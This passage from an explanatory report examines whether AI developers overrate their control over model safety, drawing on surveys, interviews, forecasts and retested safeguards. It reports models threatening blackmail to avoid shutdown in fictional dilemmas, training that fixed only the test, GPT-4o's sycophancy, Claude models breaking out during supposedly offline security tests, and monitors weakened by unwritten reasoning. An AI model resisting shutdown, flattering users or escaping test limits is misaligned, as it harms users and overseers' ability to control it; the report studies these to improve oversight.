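The preference improved forecasts in this case, because people who could modify the algorithm were more likely to use it instead of relying on their own weaker judgment. The same preference could have worse results in an AI company. Suppose managers are deciding whether to release a model with a filter that stops 70% of attacks. They may be more willing to release it if engineers can adjust the filter afterwards. This is sensible if the engineers can raise the figure to 95% within hours of finding a problem. But if they can only raise it to 72%, the managers have accepted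 nearly the same risk as with a fixed filter, when they could have waited for a better one. The managers would need to know how much the engineers can improve the filter to tell whether their greater willingness is justified.

### Observing programmers' biases

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for errors of judgment in ordinary programming with language models. They watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working on their own projects for about an hour each. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and judged that 48.8% of them involved at least one bias. The share was 56.4% for the 808 actions that involved a language model and about 44% for the rest.

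The most common category in work with the models was "instant gratification", such as pasting in unchecked code to get a quick result. It appeared in 19.3% of these actions. In another 12.6%, programmers seemed to trust a suggestion because it came from an automated system. Optimism and pessimism together accounted for about 5%. The paper's examples of biases do not include the illusion of control.

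The rates are hard to interpret. The researchers had to infer a bias from what someone did and said, and they knew when that person was using a language model. People also choose when to turn to a model, perhaps mostly for harder problems, so the model may not have caused the extra biases. Zhou and colleagues also applied an older list of biases, which let them compare their results with an earlier study of programmers who worked without language models. By that list, 47.1% of actions were biased, nearly the same as the 45.7% in the earlier study.

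The label also did little to predict which actions would go wrong. Among actions that involved a model, programmers later undid or discarded 29.8% of those labeled biased and 29.5% overall. Undoing work is an imperfect sign of a mistake, since people may never notice a security flaw. Still, a count of biases like this one is weak evidence that programmers' judgments were wrong. METR's trial is more informative because it compared a stated belief with a measured result.

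### Testing the people who build AI

None of these studies tested the safety judgments of people who build the most advanced AI models. The machine-learning experts in METR's trial included some people from leading AI companies, but they forecast how fast other people would program. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined from the inside how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic kept out of the published version. The assessment was about speed, not safety, but in this case staff at an AI company did not claim to know what their own tools achieved.

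A fairly simple experiment could test whether adjusting a filter makes engineers overconfident in it. Researchers could pair up 60 engineers at an AI company and have one member of each pair, chosen at random, spend a day adjusting a filter. The other would receive the finished filter and the complete record of tests. Both would then estimate how many of 500 new attacks the filter would stop. Suppose it stops 70%, the engineers who adjusted it predict 85% on average, and their partners predict 75%. Adjusting the filter would then have added ten points of overconfidence, and the other five would come from something both groups share, such as an easy set of earlier tests. If the two groups gave the same estimate, any overconfidence would not come from adjusting the filter.

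Such an experiment would not show how well the same engineers judge the risk of a catastrophe.

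## What AI developers say about risk and control

Surveys and interviews include people who build AI systems for a living, whom most of the experiments left out. They record what these developers believe about risk and control, but not how much control the developers actually have. Testing for an illusion of control requires both.

### "We can always just turn off our AIs"

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", comes close to stating the illusion of control. Overall, 35% agreed with it. The last three columns of the table give average ratings.

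| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

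People in industry trusted the off switch slightly less than academics did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if building AI for a living created an illusion of control. However, they were more inclined to call the risks overstated. Neither difference means much, because so few people in industry answered. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Only 16% of the respondents worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. The averages are consistent with 14 people in industry and seven in AI safety (1.29, for example, is nine points divided by seven). With only 14 people and such varied answers, the industry average could easily be off by 0.7 points in either direction.

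The safety researchers rejected the off switch much more clearly. If there were seven of them, at least five strongly disagreed and none agreed. But most of them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field did the research, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same people.

Agreeing with the statement may be reasonable. An engineer may have been thinking of a chatbot that runs on her company's own servers, which she can switch off. A safety researcher may have been thinking of a future system that hides its bad behaviour or copies itself elsewhere. The word "we" is also vague. It could mean humanity as a whole, whereas the illusion of control concerns the effect of one's own actions.

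Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms, including "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among people familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from not knowing AI safety research than from disagreeing with it.

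That is possible, but the comparison involves very few people. Only 23% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, so the 15% is three or four people. The safety researchers were probably all among those who knew it, and leaving them out raises the share to a little over 20%. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to read about overseeing it. If the literature on AI safety exaggerates the danger, reading it would make people more worried without making them more accurate.

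The survey included an experiment to test whether reading changes people's views. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

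Respondents who wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists to arrive soon also trusted the off switch more, rating it 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted such AI. This may be motivated reasoning, with people trusting the off switch because they want the technology. The influence could also run the other way, since believing that an off switch will always work is a good reason to want the technology sooner.

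Some respondents thought that catastrophic risks are overstated but that technical researchers should still consider them. Of all respondents, 43% held the first view and 77% held the second, so at least 20% must have held both.

### Developers of AI agents at IBM

Interviews can show how developers arrive at such beliefs. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they had earlier rated as relevant to their product and explained the ranking.

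The developers mostly put risks to the product first. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 to risks that would put users off, 12 to failures after launch, and 11 to breaches of regulation. They paid less attention to effects on society, such as lost jobs. Product failures can also harm people, so this doesn't show that the developers misjudged the dangers. One developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards pointed out that its mistakes could cost users heavily.

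Fourteen developers also considered how robust they thought their system was, and they tended to rank a risk lower when they trusted the system to handle it. One was not very worried about agents making up calls to software tools, because the team had adopted a well-known method for structuring an agent's reasoning and the agents "don't hallucinate anymore". The developer may well have been right. But a team that overrates a safeguard and stops looking for failures, like the programmers who would not work without AI, gets little evidence that could correct its mistake.

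Other developers instead gave priority to the risks they felt least able to control. One ranked leaks of confidential data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. A general illusion of control should make people neglect such risks.

The interviews cast more doubt on the developers' evidence than on their attitude. Ten of the 35 said they struggled to assess the risks of their agents. One, who worked on an agent for legal questions, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another could not get enough test examples from a client. In the learning tasks described earlier, participants at least knew which patients had recovered. A developer who can't tell good outcomes from bad ones can't calculate a safeguard's ΔP, even with many cases in which the safeguard was off.

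Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were unreliable, often because a language model ran them. A common safeguard is a second model that checks the agent's work. If two such checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the same model runs both checks and fails on the same cases, 20% will get through. A team that wrongly assumed the misses were unrelated would expect only a fifth of the errors that actually get through, and might never find out without correct answers to compare against.

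Developers can also neglect a risk without overrating their own control. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of some risks, for example because another team had built the component. One said they could only make the agent as reproducible as possible, and that the rest was the organisation's responsibility. This developer claimed little control, but if everyone assumes that someone else is managing the risk, the company as a whole may be badly overconfident.

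Many of the developers were frank about their weak safeguards. One described the disclaimer their team relied on as a "crappy solution". However, Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one company who had already worked on such risks, so the group was probably more aware of risk than most developers.

### Warnings from inside the leading companies

Some people at the companies with the most advanced models take the risk of AI very seriously. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk surged.

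Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated the risk of extinction to be at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

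These statements show that some people close to the technology do not feel in control of it. They are weaker evidence of how developers judge the safeguards on today's models. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger also considered current risks low. A researcher can fear what models will do in eight years and still be too confident that a current filter works.

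It is also hard to know whether public estimates match private beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, though its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly worried. Coxon, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), claimed instead that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Press reports may also overrepresent worried researchers, because those who think the danger is under control have little reason to speak up.

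According to Stanciuc, Coxon says that researchers see the hazards clearly but keep going because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If Coxon is right, a company could release a dangerous model even though its staff judged the risk accurately, and much of the problem would remain even if no developer had an illusion of control.

### Researchers and the public

The concern extends beyond a few prominent people. In one survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). In a poll that same autumn, a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

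These results cannot show whether researchers worry more or less than the public, since one question was about policy and the other about danger. A researcher might want a slowdown because of unemployment, and a member of the public might see a risk of extinction but consider it tiny.

Even a single survey can be hard to interpret. According to the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. According to the article's summary, the respondents put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 20%. These are very different findings. The average estimate would be 20% even if one scientist in five were certain of a catastrophe and the others ruled it out.

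If experts turned out to be calmer than the public, that would not show an illusion of control, because they might know more about the safeguards, or calm people might be more likely to choose a career in AI.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do allow a fairer comparison, because different groups have answered the same questions and the outcomes are known. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

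Forecasts that underestimated progress missed by much more. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

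Other bold forecasters also expected slightly faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

The company leaders expected results from their own companies' work slightly too soon. An illusion of control would produce this error, because people who overrate their influence should expect results too early. But leaders also gain from impressing investors, and they know about unreleased models. Their predictions were still closer to the truth than those of people with no stake in the outcome.

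It would be a mistake to conclude that they are also right about safety. The chance that a model causes a certain harm depends both on what it can do and on whether the safeguards hold:

chance of harm = chance that the model is capable of it × chance that the safeguards then fail

A company leader can forecast a model's abilities accurately and still underestimate the danger by trusting the safeguards too much. Suppose the leader estimates an 80% chance that next year's model could help an attacker, and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop him. The estimated chance of harm is 4%. If the 80% figure is right but the safeguards would actually fail 30% of the time, the chance of harm is 24%, six times the leader's estimate.

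People who forecast benchmark scores also get feedback that hardly anyone gets when forecasting catastrophes. They can learn the actual score within months and adjust. Todd did this, correcting two errors in his reasoning by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

Underestimating how fast AI will advance can create a safety problem. An expert who thinks a dangerous ability is five years away may see no need for safeguards now. If the ability arrives in one year, she will have been too confident that the world was safe, without overestimating the effect of her own actions.

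### Overconfident or just wrong?

Some people who follow the debate about AI risk object that critics use "overconfident" for anyone they think is mistaken. Someone who gives ten claims a 90% chance each and gets one wrong is perfectly calibrated, even if the wrong claim was the one that mattered. In the strict sense, people are overconfident when they are wrong more often than their stated probabilities imply across many claims.

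The objectors add that few safety decisions would change if all AI developers became less confident about everything. Some developers take a wait-and-see approach because they feel unable to predict what advanced AI will be like, and less confidence would only give them another reason to wait.

A developer who trusted all her safeguards a little less might still rank her risks in the same order and work on the same one first. Lower confidence would matter if it led her to spend more time on safeguards and less on new features. In the IBM interviews, ten of the developers said that work on risks competed with business priorities, which suggests that some companies have time they could shift to safeguards.

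Decisions with a fixed limit depend on how one lowers the confidence. Suppose a company releases a model only if it puts the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, and its estimate is 0.1%. If it triples the estimate to allow for overconfidence, it gets 0.3% and releases the model anyway. It could instead mix its estimate with a coin toss, giving the coin toss a weight of 10%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

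The company must now hold the model back. But under the same rule it would have to hold back every model, because even an estimate of zero becomes 5%. Developers therefore can't follow the instruction to "be less confident" until someone specifies what value the estimate should move towards.

The objection that a general loss of confidence is a poor remedy is therefore correct, but the illusion of control still matters. It is a specific error in which people overestimate their control. If a company learns that its filter stops 40% of attacks rather than the 90% it had assumed, it has a good reason to delay a release, whatever its staff think about AI in general.

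### What it would take to score a belief

Field's survey shows that experts disagree about the off switch. If they all had the same systems in mind, some of them must be wrong, but the survey cannot show which ones. The safety researchers might underrate human control, as people with a great deal of control tended to do in the experiments.

Waiting for the outcome will not help much in judging forecasts of the largest risks. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10% and another at 1%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives the decade, the first researcher will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. That favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence about who judged the risk better.

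Surveys would be more useful if researchers could check the answers. For example, a researcher could ask 50 developers how many serious flaws outside testers will find in their model within 90 days, and then compare the answers with the number found. Published statements about safeguards can be checked in a similar way when attackers or auditors later find out whether they were true.

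## Safety claims checked against later results

People can test most safety claims without waiting for a catastrophe. After a developer reports that a measure works, someone can often retest it under different conditions. Sometimes the developer does this itself, as Anthropic did with its training against blackmail.

### Training that improved the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train such behaviour out of its Claude models. The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test and trained a model on examples in which the AI behaved well.

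| Training material | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of the new material | 22% |
| Examples like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the better material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set, in which the AI advises people who face a dilemma | about 1% |

In the fourth row, training on test-like cases cut bad behaviour on the test by about 95%, but it did not improve results on Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

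This resembles the apparent control in the learning tasks, except that the medicine in those tasks did nothing. The training did change the test results, so its ΔP on the test was well above zero. The error would be to assume that the training had the same effect elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of other kinds of dilemmas both before and after the training. A team that expected the 95% reduction to carry over would estimate the new rate at 0.5%, a twentieth of the actual rate.

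It is not clear that anyone at Anthropic made this error. The company trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't report what the staff had expected, but they do show that the company checked its apparent success, found that much of it was confined to the test, and published the result.

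They also trace the original problem to training that had worked well in a narrower setting. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its material on good behaviour was ordinary chats. That had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models used tools and acted on their own, a weakness that a long run of good chats could not have revealed.

Some training does carry over to new situations. The model trained to advise people did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on test-like cases, although its training set was about a 28th the size of the larger of theirs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that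 the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours, developed methods that did worse than these. All ten problems already had good public tests, so the result may not extend to problems that are hard to measure.

A developer cannot always predict from the training material what a model will learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change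 its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey also warned that the checks may get worse. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. A claim that this monitoring works may therefore be wrong for this year's model even if it was correct for last year's.

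### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had the following evidence before the launch.

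| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Staff who talked with the model at length | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

A few experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing the response of users who had tried it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

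The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

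The user trial properly compared the new version with the old one, a kind of check that most participants in the learning tasks lacked. It probably also measured correctly whether people liked the new version better. But people tend to like flattery, so the fault itself could raise the score. A comparison condition protects against false beliefs about cause and effect only if the developer measures the outcome that matters.

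It is hard to say whether OpenAI overrated or underrated its control. The company expected a "fairly subtle update", so it underestimated how much its changes would alter the model. But it also seems to have overestimated how well its main training signal would restrain flattery. Whether this case counts for or against an illusion of control depends on which action and which effect one means.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. If they are right, the warning was more specific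 than OpenAI's account suggests.

The withdrawal was also a safety measure, and it achieved less than it seemed to. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version.

### Retests and repeated searches

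*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the failure rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

A claim that a search found everything can fail in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models during supposedly offline security tests. It knew of three at the time, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

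Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results are consistent with a search that catches as few as 47% of them. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain. Red teams can better measure what a search misses by using deliberately planted flaws.

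### Cases of possible overcaution

If developers simply misjudge their models, some of their mistakes should be false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. It released them in stages, and when it published the largest in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Some outsiders thought at the time that OpenAI had overstated the danger of GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as a way to gain experience for later, riskier models, a defence that does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

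The nine months are some evidence against OpenAI's original fear, since people had smaller versions of GPT-2 and apparently misused them little. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because the public did not have the largest model for most of that time and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. Outside researchers working with OpenAI had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

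More recently, Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons because of the risk that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their filters against biological weapons switched off.

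Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). During the trial, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances. People who had AI also tended to get further through the tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on biology problems solved at a computer, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. The trial suggests that developers who relied on written tests may have overestimated how much the mid-2025 models would help a novice in a laboratory. It does not show that the filters were a mistake, because a filter can be worth having against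 an unlikely but very large danger.

Needless caution is harder to discover than overconfidence. If a company releases a model that turns out to be harmful, users complain, as they did about ChatGPT, but if it holds back a model that would have been harmless, nobody learns that the caution was unnecessary. A list of known mistakes will therefore overrepresent overconfidence, even if developers make both kinds of mistake equally often.

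### How to score a record of claims

A few striking cases cannot show whether developers are well calibrated. For that, researchers need a list of claims, drawn up before anyone knows the results. Each entry should contain:

- the exact claim, with the model and the date
- the probability that the developer gives it
- the test that will count for or against it
- the result, or a note that nobody has tested the claim.

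In August 2019, OpenAI said that it planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 within months, but that findings from a partner or malicious use of the version already published could change the plan. OpenAI told readers what kind of evidence mattered, but not how much misuse would be enough to change the plan or how likely it thought that was. The published accounts of the other cases don't give a probability stated beforehand by the developer either, so nobody can score these judgments for calibration.

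Suppose a company makes 20 claims that a safeguard will meet some target, each with 90% confidence. Outsiders test eight of them, and five hold. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a claim that holds counts as 1 and a claim that fails counts as 0:

Brier score = (5 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 8 = 0.31

Lower scores are better. This company's confident claims did worse as forecasts than giving every claim a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25.

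Whether the company is overconfident in general depends on the 12 untested claims. If the outsiders picked their eight at random, the five successes and three failures are fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated company would do this badly only about 4% of the time. But if they picked the eight that looked weakest, and the other 12 would all have held, then 17 of the 20 claims were correct. A well-calibrated company would get 17 or fewer about a third of the time, so in that case the results are hardly any evidence of overconfidence.

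The main weakness of the evidence from retested defences is that a researcher who wants to show that testing is poor has a reason to choose defences she expects to break. The 12 results are still alarming because so many of the defences failed so badly, but they cannot be generalised to all safeguards. Outside reviewers of a risk report could ask for the full list of a company's claims, including the untested ones.

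The same list should include warnings. If a company estimates that each of ten models has a 30% chance of being able to cause a certain kind of harm without a filter, about three should turn out to be able to cause it. If none can, the company is probably too cautious, and its record should show this as clearly as it shows a failed safeguard.

### Other explanations for failed claims

Even if developers were shown to be consistently overconfident, the cause would still be unclear, though commercial pressure is an obvious candidate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that users came back more often to the version it launched. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the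 end of the year. Managers under such pressure might see a risk clearly and accept it. But OpenAI says it took users' approval as a sign of quality, and this may also be true, since the same figures measured both quality and commercial success.

Anthropic's search was incomplete partly because the company hurried. It says it used a quicker method in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. Its staff may have known that a quick search could miss something.

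Weak tests can mislead people even when they have plenty of time and no product to sell. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences for machine-learning systems in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of those defences had tried to test them against attackers who adapt, but such testing is difficult and theirs was incomplete. Their results would have misled readers as well as the developers themselves.

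Selective reporting can make developers look better or worse than they are. A company may publish its successes and keep quiet about its failures, while journalists and researchers have more reason to write about a safeguard that failed than about one that worked as promised.

To distinguish an illusion of control from general optimism about a model, researchers would have to ask developers how often the model fails with a safeguard and how often it would fail without it. Suppose the true rates are 8% and 10%, so the safeguard lowers the failure rate by 2 percentage points. A team that answers 2% and 4% is too optimistic about the model but right about the safeguard's effect. A team that answers 8% and 30% has an illusion of control, because it knows how often the model fails now but thinks the safeguard lowers the rate by 22 points.

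The researchers would then have to compare the team with outsiders who had seen the same test results. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Staff are less confident in private than the company is in public |
| Haste | Staff know which checks they skipped, and the error shrinks when they have more time |
| Weak tests | Outsiders who see the same results are as mistaken as the team |
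| Selective reporting | The error disappears when all claims are counted |
| Illusion of control | The team credits its safeguard with a larger effect than outsiders do, and the outsiders are closer to the truth |

The predictions overlap somewhat. Commercial pressure can change what people privately believe, and a team may know things about its safeguard that the test results don't show. The comparison would therefore work best with anonymous answers, payment for accuracy and a new test to determine who was right.

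No one seems to have collected such figures at an AI company. The known cases offer slight evidence against the idea that involvement breeds false confidence. At OpenAI, the people who worked on ChatGPT's tone were the ones who objected to the update. At Anthropic, people who had worked on the training reported that it had succeeded only on the test. If close involvement reliably produced an illusion of control, these people should have been among the last to notice the problems. But teams that never noticed a problem would not appear in these accounts.

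## What reduces the bias in experiments

The most direct remedy for the illusion of control is a lesson of about 90 minutes that teaches people to ask what would have happened without a given action. Psychologists have tested it on more than 1,600 Spanish school students. Other methods target overconfidence in general, and researchers have seldom checked whether they also reduce the illusion of control.

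### A lesson with a useless ring

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, describe how instructors taught the lesson in schools.

1. They handed out metal rings and claimed that a top laboratory had made them from a new material that improves physical and mental abilities. The students solved a maze and played a memory game while wearing the ring. Volunteers then did balancing and stretching exercises in front of the class, first without the ring and then with it.
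2. They revealed that the ring did nothing.
3. They explained what a proper test would have needed. Nobody had tried the maze without the ring, and the volunteers could have improved through practice. To judge a cold remedy, one must know how many people recover without it. The comparison must also be fair, so it is no use comparing a fertilised field in rainy Bilbao with an unfertilised one in the Sahara.

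The trick is useful because people tend to think only others are biased. In the main study, 90% of the students who wore the ring said it worked at least a little.

Afterwards the students played doctors in a learning task with two fictitious drugs. Patients recovered 75% of the time whether or not they took the first drug. The second drug raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. Including it tests whether the lesson merely makes people sceptical of everything, because they would then also underrate a drug that works.

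An earlier version of the lesson used a small metal bar instead of a ring. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* reports how that version worked with 62 adolescents at a summer camp on technology and robotics. Half of them took the test before the lesson and half after it. They rated each drug from 0 to 100.

| | Useless drug | Working drug |
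|---|---|---|
| Tested before the lesson | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| Tested after the lesson | 30.6 | 71.8 |

The lesson halved the illusion and barely changed how the students judged the drug that worked. But the students had chosen to attend a technology camp, and nobody retested them later.

Martínez and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. They ran a pilot with 287 students, a main study with 1,668 students in 40 schools, and a follow-up with 353 students six months later. For the useless drug, they report effects of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.27. They call these figures *d*, which usually means a difference in standard deviations, but their test statistics show that the figures are rank-biserial correlations. These reflect how often a randomly chosen student who had the lesson rates the useless drug lower than a randomly chosen student who did not. If the lesson had no effect, this would happen 50% of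 the time, counting ties as half.

| Study | Pairs in which the taught student gave the lower rating |
|---|---|
| Pilot | 72% |
| Main study | 74% |
| Six months later | 63% |

Ratings of the working drug did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three studies.

The follow-up used a new story, in which students tested an injection meant to make hostile aliens harmless, so the lesson's effect carried over to a subject the instructors had never mentioned. However, unlike the classmates they were compared with, the taught students had done a similar task six months earlier, so practice could explain part of the difference. In the main study, pandemic rules forced the researchers to assign whole classes to the lesson instead of individual students. The other classes attended an equally long workshop on astronomy and space travel, so a general boost from science teaching is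 unlikely to explain the lesson's effect.

The lesson also led students to give the useless drug less often. In the main study, students who had taken the lesson gave the drug to 53% of their patients, compared with 66% among the others, so they saw more untreated patients. The researchers attributed roughly a third of the lesson's effect on ratings to this difference. The rest probably came from students paying more attention to the untreated patients they saw.

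An engineer who isn't allowed to switch off a safeguard on a public AI model can't collect more cases without the safeguard, even if she understands why they matter. But she can still give more weight to the few she has.

### Payment against information

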